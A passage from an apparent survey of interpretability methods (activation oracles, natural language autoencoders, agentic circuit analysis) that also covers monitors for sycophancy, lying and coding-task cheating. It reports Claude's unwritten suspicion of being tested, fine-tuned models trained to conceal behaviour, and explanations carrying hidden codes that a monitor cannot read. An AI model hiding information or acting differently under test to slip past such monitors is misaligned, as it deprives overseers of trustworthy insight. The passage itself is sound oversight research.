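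### Better oracles

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix the vague and invented answers by changing the training. They thought many of the LatentQA questions asked for details that are hard to recover from the activations, which could teach an oracle to guess. They replaced these questions with new ones based on the target model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly present in its activations.

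They also trained the oracle to predict text that the target model had written, supplied activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and added the activations at twice the strength. The oracle's score on their benchmark, AObench, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change. The oracle's score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and its answers became noticeably more specific.

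Bauer and colleagues describe the gain in capability as marginal. Oracles they trained on particular tasks could usually match linear probes but never clearly beat them. An oracle may still be worth using for questions that have no existing probe or that need open-ended answers. The number of activations also matters. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty. With fifty, it did better than the plain model did from the text alone.

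Zhao and colleagues instead made text inversion an explicit step. In their method, AVPO, one model rebuilds the input text from an activation, and a second model answers questions using only the rebuilt text. They trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserve the gist, details, names and numbers. This raised the overall score to 0.61 on Llama and 0.59 on Mistral, above the other methods they tested. A person can check whether an error in an answer was already in the rebuilt text. However, 28% of the Llama reconstructions were highly repetitive, and the model that judged the answers had also supplied the training signal. Because the method is designed to recover the input, it also can't reveal anything else about the target model.

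Newer oracles do not always beat simpler forms of monitoring. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested one for Qwen3.6-27B on several kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, lying and cheating on coding tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a different language model that only read the transcripts.

The same work proposes doing without inserted activations. It adds an "observer" role to the target model, alongside the user and assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and the researchers train it on questions whose answers they can check against the assistant's behaviour. Because the observer is part of the same network, it has access to everything the assistant computed during the conversation. Its average AUROC was 0.907, but the tests covered only yes-or-no questions on one model, and one test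 had just 40 examples. The observer may also have learned to predict how the assistant behaves without learning to report what happens inside it.

### Sparse concepts and weight changes

An activation oracle goes straight from activations to an answer, with no intermediate step for a person to inspect. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds one, in which an encoder compresses the activations into a sparse set of concepts, meaning that only a few are active at a time. A language model, called the decoder, then has to work from these concepts. To train the pair, the researchers split passages of web text into three consecutive parts and have the decoder predict the last. As with the activation oracle, the text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything.

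The training objective included an extra term to keep concepts active, because some would otherwise stop being used. Without this term, the concepts' interpretability stopped improving or declined. Unlike with an ordinary oracle, an auditor can check which concepts were active when the decoder gave an answer. But someone still has to label the concepts, and those labels can be wrong in the same ways as labels for SAE features. The decoder can also use its own knowledge of language to fill in what the concepts leave out.

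Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, ask about a different object, the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. This change can consist of many millions of numbers, so it doesn't fit into a placeholder in a prompt. Their solution is to apply the change directly to the explainer's weights. Let M be the original model, δ the weight change and A an adapter that they train to describe such changes. The explainer is M + A, and applying δ to it gives

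(M + A) + δ = (M + δ) + A.

The right-hand side is the fine-tuned model with the adapter added. The team can therefore train one adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it differs from the original, instead of building a separate explainer that reads weight changes. They start from a copy of M because M already responds to changes in its own weights, and training can build on that response.

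This could let an auditor skip the search for a prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour, because the weight change is present on every input. But the fine-tuned model helps produce the description. If its fine-tuning also taught it to conceal something, the adapter has to overcome that training, and a test on models that were never taught to hide anything wouldn't show whether the adapter can.

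## Turning an activation into text and back

An activation oracle answers only the question someone asks, so it is little help to an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a problem. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and used it in safety tests of Anthropic's Claude models. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, NLA explanations helped the team trace the fault to the model's training data.

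Researchers don't need questions with known answers to train an NLA, because the original activation serves as the correct answer. But training doesn't check whether the text is true, and most later work on NLAs is about how much this matters.

### The round trip

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe an activation, along with a special token. The software replaces that token's vector with the saved activation h, and the verbalizer then generates an explanation, z.

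The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that h came from. It processes z inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations to length 1 and train the pair to minimise the average squared error:

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖².

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

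FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) from a recipe and (0, 1) from a legal contract. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it, so the denominator of the FVE is 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the recipe and (0.28, 0.96) for the contract, the squared errors are 0.40 and 0.08. Their average is L = 0.24, so FVE = 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. If it returned (1, 0) for both, the errors would be 0 and 2, so L would be 1 and the FVE would be −1. A negative FVE means the reconstruction is worse than guessing the average activation.

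### Two stages of training

A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never processed an activation in place of a token's vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and lists the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude is given only the text, so this stage trains the pair on Claude's guesses about what the activation contains.

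The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation and earns higher rewards for those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations, and a penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its starting point. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 and, for Gemma-3-27B, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

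The explanations also became more informative during training. The team tested them on five tasks in which the activation should contain a known piece of information, such as the user's occupation, and scores rose for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83% to 86% for the Opus 4.6 NLA on a classification task. The team notes that a language model given the input text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these scores measure progress in training and not an advantage over simpler methods.

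The team also tried turning verbalizers into activation oracles by fine-tuning them on questions and answers. This worked better than starting from a model with no previous training on activations. But first training a model to predict the text before an activation, as Karvonen and Chua's team had done, often worked about as well and took less compute.

Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method two months earlier in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, using Qwen3-8B. To check that the descriptions were specific, Chalnev rebuilt an activation from each one and looked for the closest match among 1,000 originals. The match was correct 95.7% of the time, but many of the descriptions were wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. A description can evidently identify an activation without being a good account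 of it, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) develops this distinction into a broader criticism.

Linear probes beat the descriptions on all six of Chalnev's classification tasks. On sentiment, a probe scored 88.5% and a judge model that read the descriptions scored 72.5%. On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right answer, although a probe could recover the first digit every time.

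### Good reconstructions from false text

Chalnev explains that the training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original activation, whether or not the text describes that activation. In the invented example, if the verbalizer always wrote "a speech by a king" for recipes, the reconstructor could learn to return the recipe's activation from that phrase, and the FVE would be just as high.

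Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, showed that something close to this can happen. They warm-started an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with statements that Claude had written to be related to the text but false. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for one with a normal warm start, but a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims implausible, meaning false of the text. In another test, they added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. So the training can leave false text in place if it helps the reconstructor, though it removes text that doesn't help.

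False explanations work so well partly because they often end with something true. Claude nearly always quoted the final word of the snippet correctly, even when instructed to make every statement false. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the final token, and its FVE reached 0.67. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the input instead of an explanation, and its FVE on new documents was 0.64. The models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a reconstructor can apparently reach an FVE in the usual range from little more than the end of the input.

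A verbalizer could also hide information in its choice of words or the order of its paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly after each change, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they removed contradictory claims or cut an explanation to two or three sentences, but those edits also remove information. The results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or layout.

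They are weaker evidence against a code that depends on what the sentences mean. If "king" stood for recipes, a French translation would still mention a king. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small models trained on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes, where the truth of every claim was known. The test changes one claim, c, to a false alternative and measures how much the reconstruction suffers:

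Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed),

where r is the similarity between the reconstruction and the original activation, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim is "grounded" if the drop exceeds a small threshold. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on claims that were false. Dingeto then gave the same explanations to a reconstructor trained separately. The grounding of the coded claims fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23, while that of true claims survived. The codes therefore worked only between the two models that had trained together.

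Dingeto found a different problem in an NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructions were good (r = 0.84), but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The true figure is probably higher, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relied on the general subject rather than particular facts. Many of those facts may not have been in the activation, because probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general subject.

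### How much of an explanation is true

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA into claims and compare each with the input text. Zhang and Turner report that, in that comparison, the text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records correctly mentioned the Joseon dynasty but also named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an explanation of a rhyme about a carrot included an invented quotation about wearing a white jacket.

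Repetition helps separate true claims from false ones. The team ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. They therefore look for broad themes that recur across tokens and give little weight to a single detail. The reconstructor is less helpful for checking claims. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

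These figures all cover claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. The more interesting claims are about what the model is planning or inferring, and their error rate is unknown.

In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, even though true claims help the reconstructor more. Results on smaller open models were worse. In Zhang and Turner's normally trained NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NLAs were retrained on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common as the FVE rose. It also reports that in four NLAs released by Anthropic, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported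 or contradicted by the text. This measure is strict, because a claim can lack support in the text without being false. The teams used different models, judges and definitions, any of which could explain why only some of them saw confabulation increase.

The explanations became more useful at the same time. Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a judge model who lent the book. They measured how much more probability the judge gave to the right answer after reading the matching explanation than after reading the other sentence's explanation. This gap widened considerably during training. An explanation can therefore help answer a question even when most of its claims are unsupported.

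### Editing an explanation to change the output

The reconstructor can also turn an edited explanation into an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

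h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The team counts the intervention as successful about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did in Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning of rhymes.

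The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might have promoted that word without affecting any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit mentioned no particular answer. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the activation at the end of the formula and intervened as before. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change of direction. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

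Neither experiment tests the whole explanation. The intervention uses only the difference between two texts, so false claims that appear in both should largely cancel out.

A changed answer also doesn't prove that the edited sentence gave the cause of the original answer. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can Activation Verbalizers Surface an Internal Chain of Thought?*, looked for mistakes mentioned in explanations of Gemma 3 27B's wrong answers to maths problems. In one problem Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, and the explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are irrelevant to the problem but the smallest of which is 561. Editing the mistake out of the explanation led Gemma to the right answer. But across 65 such problems, edits of this kind produced the right answer 11 times and edits taken from a different problem did so 10 times, so any sufficiently strong disturbance seems to have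 worked about as well.

### What the model doesn't write down

Researchers would most like an NLA to reveal things the model has inferred but not written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They couldn't check this directly, so they varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as test-aware if any explanation referred to an evaluation.

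By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, Anthropic reports a rate of 26%, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it about the same.

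These results are consistent, but the verbalizer may sometimes recognise a benchmark's format even when the model has drawn no conclusion from it. The team thinks this is less likely than when asking the model a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives one activation rather than the whole conversation. The measure can also miss obvious cases. In a blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because few of the 50 tokens were near the relevant sentence. The team uses the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

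Bazzani and Mossing found another case in which explanations contain information that the model has but can't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. However, an auditor could more simply give the text to a more capable model, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

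Calculations that a model doesn't write down are a harder test. Hu and Greenblatt gave models about 900 competition maths problems and had them answer immediately, without written working. They read the NLA's explanation at the last token before the answer. The table gives results for the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each got 45 right.

| Content of the explanation | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
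|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least hints at how the model got there | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Gives a fairly coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The explanations are least informative about wrong answers, where an auditor would most want them. Even coherent explanations may be invented, because a verbalizer that recovers the problem and guesses the answer can make up plausible steps in between. This is easier when the answer is right. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake explanations from the problem statements alone. The best of ten fakes led to as good a reconstruction of the activation as the real explanation, although a single fake usually did not.

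The reconstructions were also too coarse to follow a calculation closely. When Hu and Greenblatt varied only the price of a can of soup in one problem, all three NLAs they tested reconstructed the activations less accurately than a fixed average would have, which is equivalent to a negative FVE. Gemma's NLA still captured some of the differences, but Qwen2.5's seemed to capture none of them.

Some of these failures may occur because Gemma has not yet computed its answer at the layer the NLA reads, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In a tentative test, linear probes could not predict the answer from that layer but could from the last one.

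### Attempts to make the explanations more accurate

Lek and colleagues blame part of the problem on what the training rewards. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is useful. But the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor still has no good single guess, and the explanation earns nothing. In general, the lowest error the reconstructor can achieve is

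2 − 2 ‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to explanation z. Information that doesn't change this average goes unrewarded.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation and is trained to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" is now enough to identify the direction as right. The reward sums how much the explanation helps at many noise levels. Compared with ordinary NLAs that the team had trained on the same models, the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% on Apertus-v1.5-8B. Accuracy on the classification tasks barely changed. This is an improvement, but most claims are still unsupported, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't check them against the text.

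Dingeto argues for changing the target model instead. An attempt to reward the verbalizer for grounded claims had raised the reward without making the claims better grounded. In Dingeto's method, RECAP, researchers choose facts in advance and add small linear classifiers to the target model during its training, so that it learns to keep those facts easy to read from its activations while also learning to predict text. In the synthetic setting, new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the chosen facts were whether particular words had occurred in the text. When an NLA mentioned a word, it was in the text 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without RECAP.

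A new probe did better than the NLA. It separated the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. It still worked when an adversary inserted a falsehood into the explanations while keeping the reconstruction score high. With 64 chosen words, the harm to the model's predictions was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 it was noticeable. RECAP gave no benefit for words outside the chosen set. It also has to be part of the target model's training, so it can't help someone examining a finished model. If researchers have to decide beforehand which facts matter, they lose the main advantage of an NLA over a probe.

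The more obvious remedy is to reward accuracy directly. Zhao and colleagues train for accurate reconstruction of the input text, and even their 4-billion-parameter version did better than verbalizers built from the larger models whose activations it read. Bazzani and Mossing kept the NLA design and had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly because the explanations became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one described a "likely university setting".

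Applying the extra reward only in the last 50 rounds of training worked better. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the text became only slightly vaguer. However, the NLA got worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected into the model's activations. Another limitation is that the judge can check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, so it doesn't directly train the NLA to make them more accurate.

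Bazzani and Mossing also expanded the NLA's input. Their baseline NLA was trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for some secret words it did better with activations from earlier layers. The improved version receives activations from 28 layers, along with a learned mixture from earlier positions in the text. Together with the late accuracy reward, this raised scores on most of their tests, but not on judging a blogger's age or telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The result on misleading hints is consistent with Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' finding that tools for reading activations did not help predict the effects of changing a prompt.

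Compute limits all of these versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs generate about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Averaging activations over a stretch of text would reduce the number of explanations needed, but Bazzani and Mossing found that the best length depends on the target of the search. Averaging diluted secret words, which showed up mostly at one position, but it made signs that the model had fabricated a record easier to find, because they were present throughout the fabricated passage.

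More training does not reliably fix this either. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve runs for 500 rounds each. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and injected concepts for most of the training, but they got worse at describing how the model solved maths problems and at identifying when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. This is probably because explanations have limited space, so details that help the reconstructor replace others that would help an auditor. Someone training an NLA for audits therefore can't use the FVE to decide when to stop, and needs separate tests for each kind of information the audit depends on.

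## Letting an agent design the experiments

Activation oracles and NLAs turn an activation into words in one step, so someone has to check the result afterwards. An agent can check its findings as it investigates. It chooses an experiment, software runs it on the target model, and the agent reads the result before choosing the next one. Wang and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit by hand in much the same way.

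### One attention head, step by step

Haklay and colleagues built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. A researcher gives it 20 prompts from a task and the name of one component, such as head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small. The agent has four tools, which show where a head attends, apply the logit lens to a component's output, patch activations from one prompt into another, and list each token's position. In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, writes three to five possible explanations, and requests new experiments, stating the purpose of each. It stops when it writes a final description and requests no more experiments.

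In one run on head 9.9, the starting evidence already suggested the answer. When Kenneth was about to give something to Ryan, the head put 0.87 of its attention on "Ryan", and the logit lens showed that its output promoted the same name. The agent wrote five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, anyone who isn't performing the action, or a name near the start of the text. To tell these apart, the agent tried sentences without any giving ("Sarah talked to"), changed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, and that it works for people but not for companies.

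This is close to Wang and colleagues' account of the head as a Name Mover, but some of the details look wrong. The agent wrote that the head carries information about position and not about which name it is, although Wang and colleagues showed that the head's output contains the name. The agent also credited the head with identifying the recipient, but that depends on the S-Inhibition Heads in earlier layers. The agent studied each component separately, so it could not easily have discovered this dependence.

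Most of the labelling methods described earlier make a single pass over a fixed set of results instead of running a loop. A loop uses more compute, so it has to produce better explanations to be worth using.

### Functions with known answers

The surest way to test whether an agent reaches the right conclusion is to give it something whose workings are already known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 small functions written for this purpose. The agent can only choose a function's inputs and observe its outputs, so the test measures skill at experimenting, not at reading activations.

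There are four kinds of function. Numeric functions are formulas such as ax + b, some with added noise or with an interval where the output is wrong. String functions transform text, for instance by reversing a word and then replacing a letter. Entity functions imitate a neuron by scoring how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Relation functions map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, and some return "undefined" for inputs from part of the world. A language model, Vicuna-13B, implements the entity and relation functions.

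For numeric functions, the agent also writes code. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, the code passes when

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1.

For string functions, the code has to give exactly the right output on test inputs. Schwettmann and colleagues score descriptions in words with a multiple-choice test. For example, a second model is given the description "country to capital" and has to pick the matching example from "Germany, Berlin", "Germany, Europe" and "ruby, red", so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

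The best agent in 2023 used GPT-4 and failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code passed for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. One reason was that agents tended to start with simple words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. They also missed small regions where a function behaved differently. Agents built on Llama 2 often invented a function's output without running it.

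The GPT-4 agent could also run good experiments and still draw the wrong conclusion. One numeric function falls from 9.7 to 0.7, mostly between x = 4 and x = 8. The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at x = 6 and 1.23 at x = 7, but it wrote that the drop happens between −6 and 0.

Schwettmann and colleagues also compared the agent with a single pass over ten fixed inputs. The single pass scored higher on entity functions (0.89 against 0.56), while the agent scored slightly higher on relations (0.78 against 0.74). The comparison favours the single pass, because people had chosen the ten inputs so that two were related to the function, while the agent had to find relevant inputs itself. When the agent started from the same ten inputs and could then run more experiments, it scored the same as the single pass on entities (0.89) but rose to 0.92 on relations,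 so the extra experiments helped only on relations.

### Does the loop improve labels?

SAE features have no known correct labels, but researchers can compare labels from a loop with labels from a single pass. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 120 features from three language models. GPT-5 proposed several explanations of each feature, wrote text that should activate it, measured the result, and then accepted, rejected or revised each explanation. The single-pass labels also came from GPT-5, through Neuronpedia, a website that hosts feature labels.

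An agent's experiments can show that a label is too broad. One feature in Qwen3-4B had the single-pass label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". When the agent tried "won't" and "don't", the feature stayed inactive, so the agent narrowed the label to "can't". Presumably most of the original passages contained "can't", and a model that only reads such passages cannot tell which parts of the pattern activate the feature.

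In the main comparison, a model wrote new sentences from each label, and Han and colleagues counted how many activated the feature strongly. Averaged over the models and layers, the share rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Labels improved much less at predicting activations on existing passages, where the average correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The first test closely resembles what the loop does while refining a label, so a large gain there is less surprising. That test also rewards narrow labels, as Oikarinen and colleagues pointed out about input synthesis in general.

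A second result gives little evidence that an agent's revisions improve feature labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent revise a single-pass label up to four times, then ranked all the versions on seven measures. Four of the five candidates were revised labels, so a revised label would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a revised label came first for 79% of 300 features. With Claude 4 Sonnet, it was 83% of 60 features, or 50 where chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first 34% to 39% of the time, well above the 20% expected by chance, which suggests that the typical revision made the label worse.

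Some revisions were clearly improvements. One feature had a label about "knowledge and understanding" in technology, but the agent found that the feature mainly responds to informal French. The win rates, however, don't show that such improvements are typical.

### Networks built to contain a known algorithm

The functions in FIND have no internal parts, so to test whether an agent can explain the parts of a network, researchers need a network whose algorithm they know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that makes such networks by converting short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed around the operations a transformer can perform. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so the networks in a later collection, InterpBench, are retrained to have more natural weights while keeping each step of the program in the same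 component.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned 84 of these networks into a test for agents. They left out InterpBench's two IOI networks because an agent might remember the published answer. For each network, the agent receives a few example inputs and outputs and a list of the components that matter (163 across all the networks). It must describe each component, assign it to one of five categories, and say what the whole network does.

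One network reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position t, the fraction of letters so far that are "x":

y_t = (1/t) · Σ_{i≤t} 1{letter i is "x"}.

For "c, x, a" the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP block in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the results. The agent found that the MLP block's outputs for "x" were about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 of each other. It guessed that the block detects "x" and tested this by replacing the block's output at an "x" with its output at another letter. The network's answer changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed (an effect of 0.97, where 1 is complete), and the reverse replacement gave 0.99.

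Khan and colleagues ran the same loop with four language models:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Networks whose task the agent described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

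The category scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 163 components, 72 are MLP blocks that transform each position separately and 32 are attention heads that summarise several positions. A rule that put every MLP block in the first category and every attention head in the second would be right 64% of the time without any experiments. The descriptions are a better test, and even the best agents got only a little over half the available marks for them.

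An agent can also work out a network's task from the examples alone. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the task as often as the structured agent did (77%), but it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed activations, and in the remaining four it never loaded the network.

Still, the experiments seem to help. When Khan and colleagues removed the causal tests, Gemini's accuracy on the task fell from 83% to 69% and Claude's from 75% to 65%. The quality of their component descriptions also fell, by 0.06 and 0.07 respectively.

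Agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. On a sample of 17 components, people judged almost all the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini to be fully supported by what the agent had observed. The plans for testing them scored between 1.24 and 1.71 out of 2. In one network, an MLP block detects spam keywords one word at a time, but an agent hypothesised that it combines information from earlier words. The agent planned to disrupt the block on spam words and see whether performance dropped. Performance would drop whether or not the block used earlier words, so the experiment couldn't test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half its code failed.

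*Mechanist* (2026) gives the checking to a separate agent. One agent proposes hypotheses, another runs experiments using a library of 32 interpretability methods, and a third evaluates the experiments and checks whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, data or models. GPT-5.4 reviews the work independently, and a fourth agent decides what to revise. Separating the checking addresses the right weakness, but language models still do it and could make the same kind of mistake.

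Success on these small networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a correlation between a component's output and the answer as proof that the component helped to produce the answer.

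*AlgZoo*, a collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC offers them as challenging tests of interpretability despite their small size. The tasks are known, but nobody wrote the algorithms the networks learned, so there is no program to check an agent's answer against. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses a hand-built method to try to recover a program from a trained transformer, the reverse of what the compiler does. This gives researchers a non-agent method to compare against on this kind of network.

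### Six published circuits

For models trained in the ordinary way, the closest thing to an answer key is published expert analysis. Haklay and colleagues collected six circuit analyses. Two concern the IOI task, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. In the other four, a model gives a war an end year later than its start year, completes an acronym, recalls the colour of an object, or recalls which object is in a box. Each circuit has 8 to 64 components, which the experts sorted by function into two to seven groups.

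After the agent had described every component, GPT-5 matched each description to one of the experts' groups. Claude also sorted the components into its own groups, using only the descriptions and the evidence the agent had cited. Haklay and colleagues compared these groups with the experts'. They ran each analysis three times and repeated the sorting five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

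The agent and a single pass both came fairly close to the experts. In the single pass, Claude received the results of every tool on ten prompts, including patching experiments with randomly chosen alternatives, and wrote its description at once. Neither system was consistently better, probably because the standard experiments were enough to identify a component's general role. In the run on head 9.9, the agent's first hypothesis already described a head that finds and promotes the recipient, and the later experiments mostly tested how far this applied. The scoring could not reflect that extra work, since the judge only had to match the description to the nearest group.

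Some of the groups are also easy to tell apart without understanding the circuit. In the task about wars, the experts put the eight attention heads in one group and the four MLP blocks in the other.

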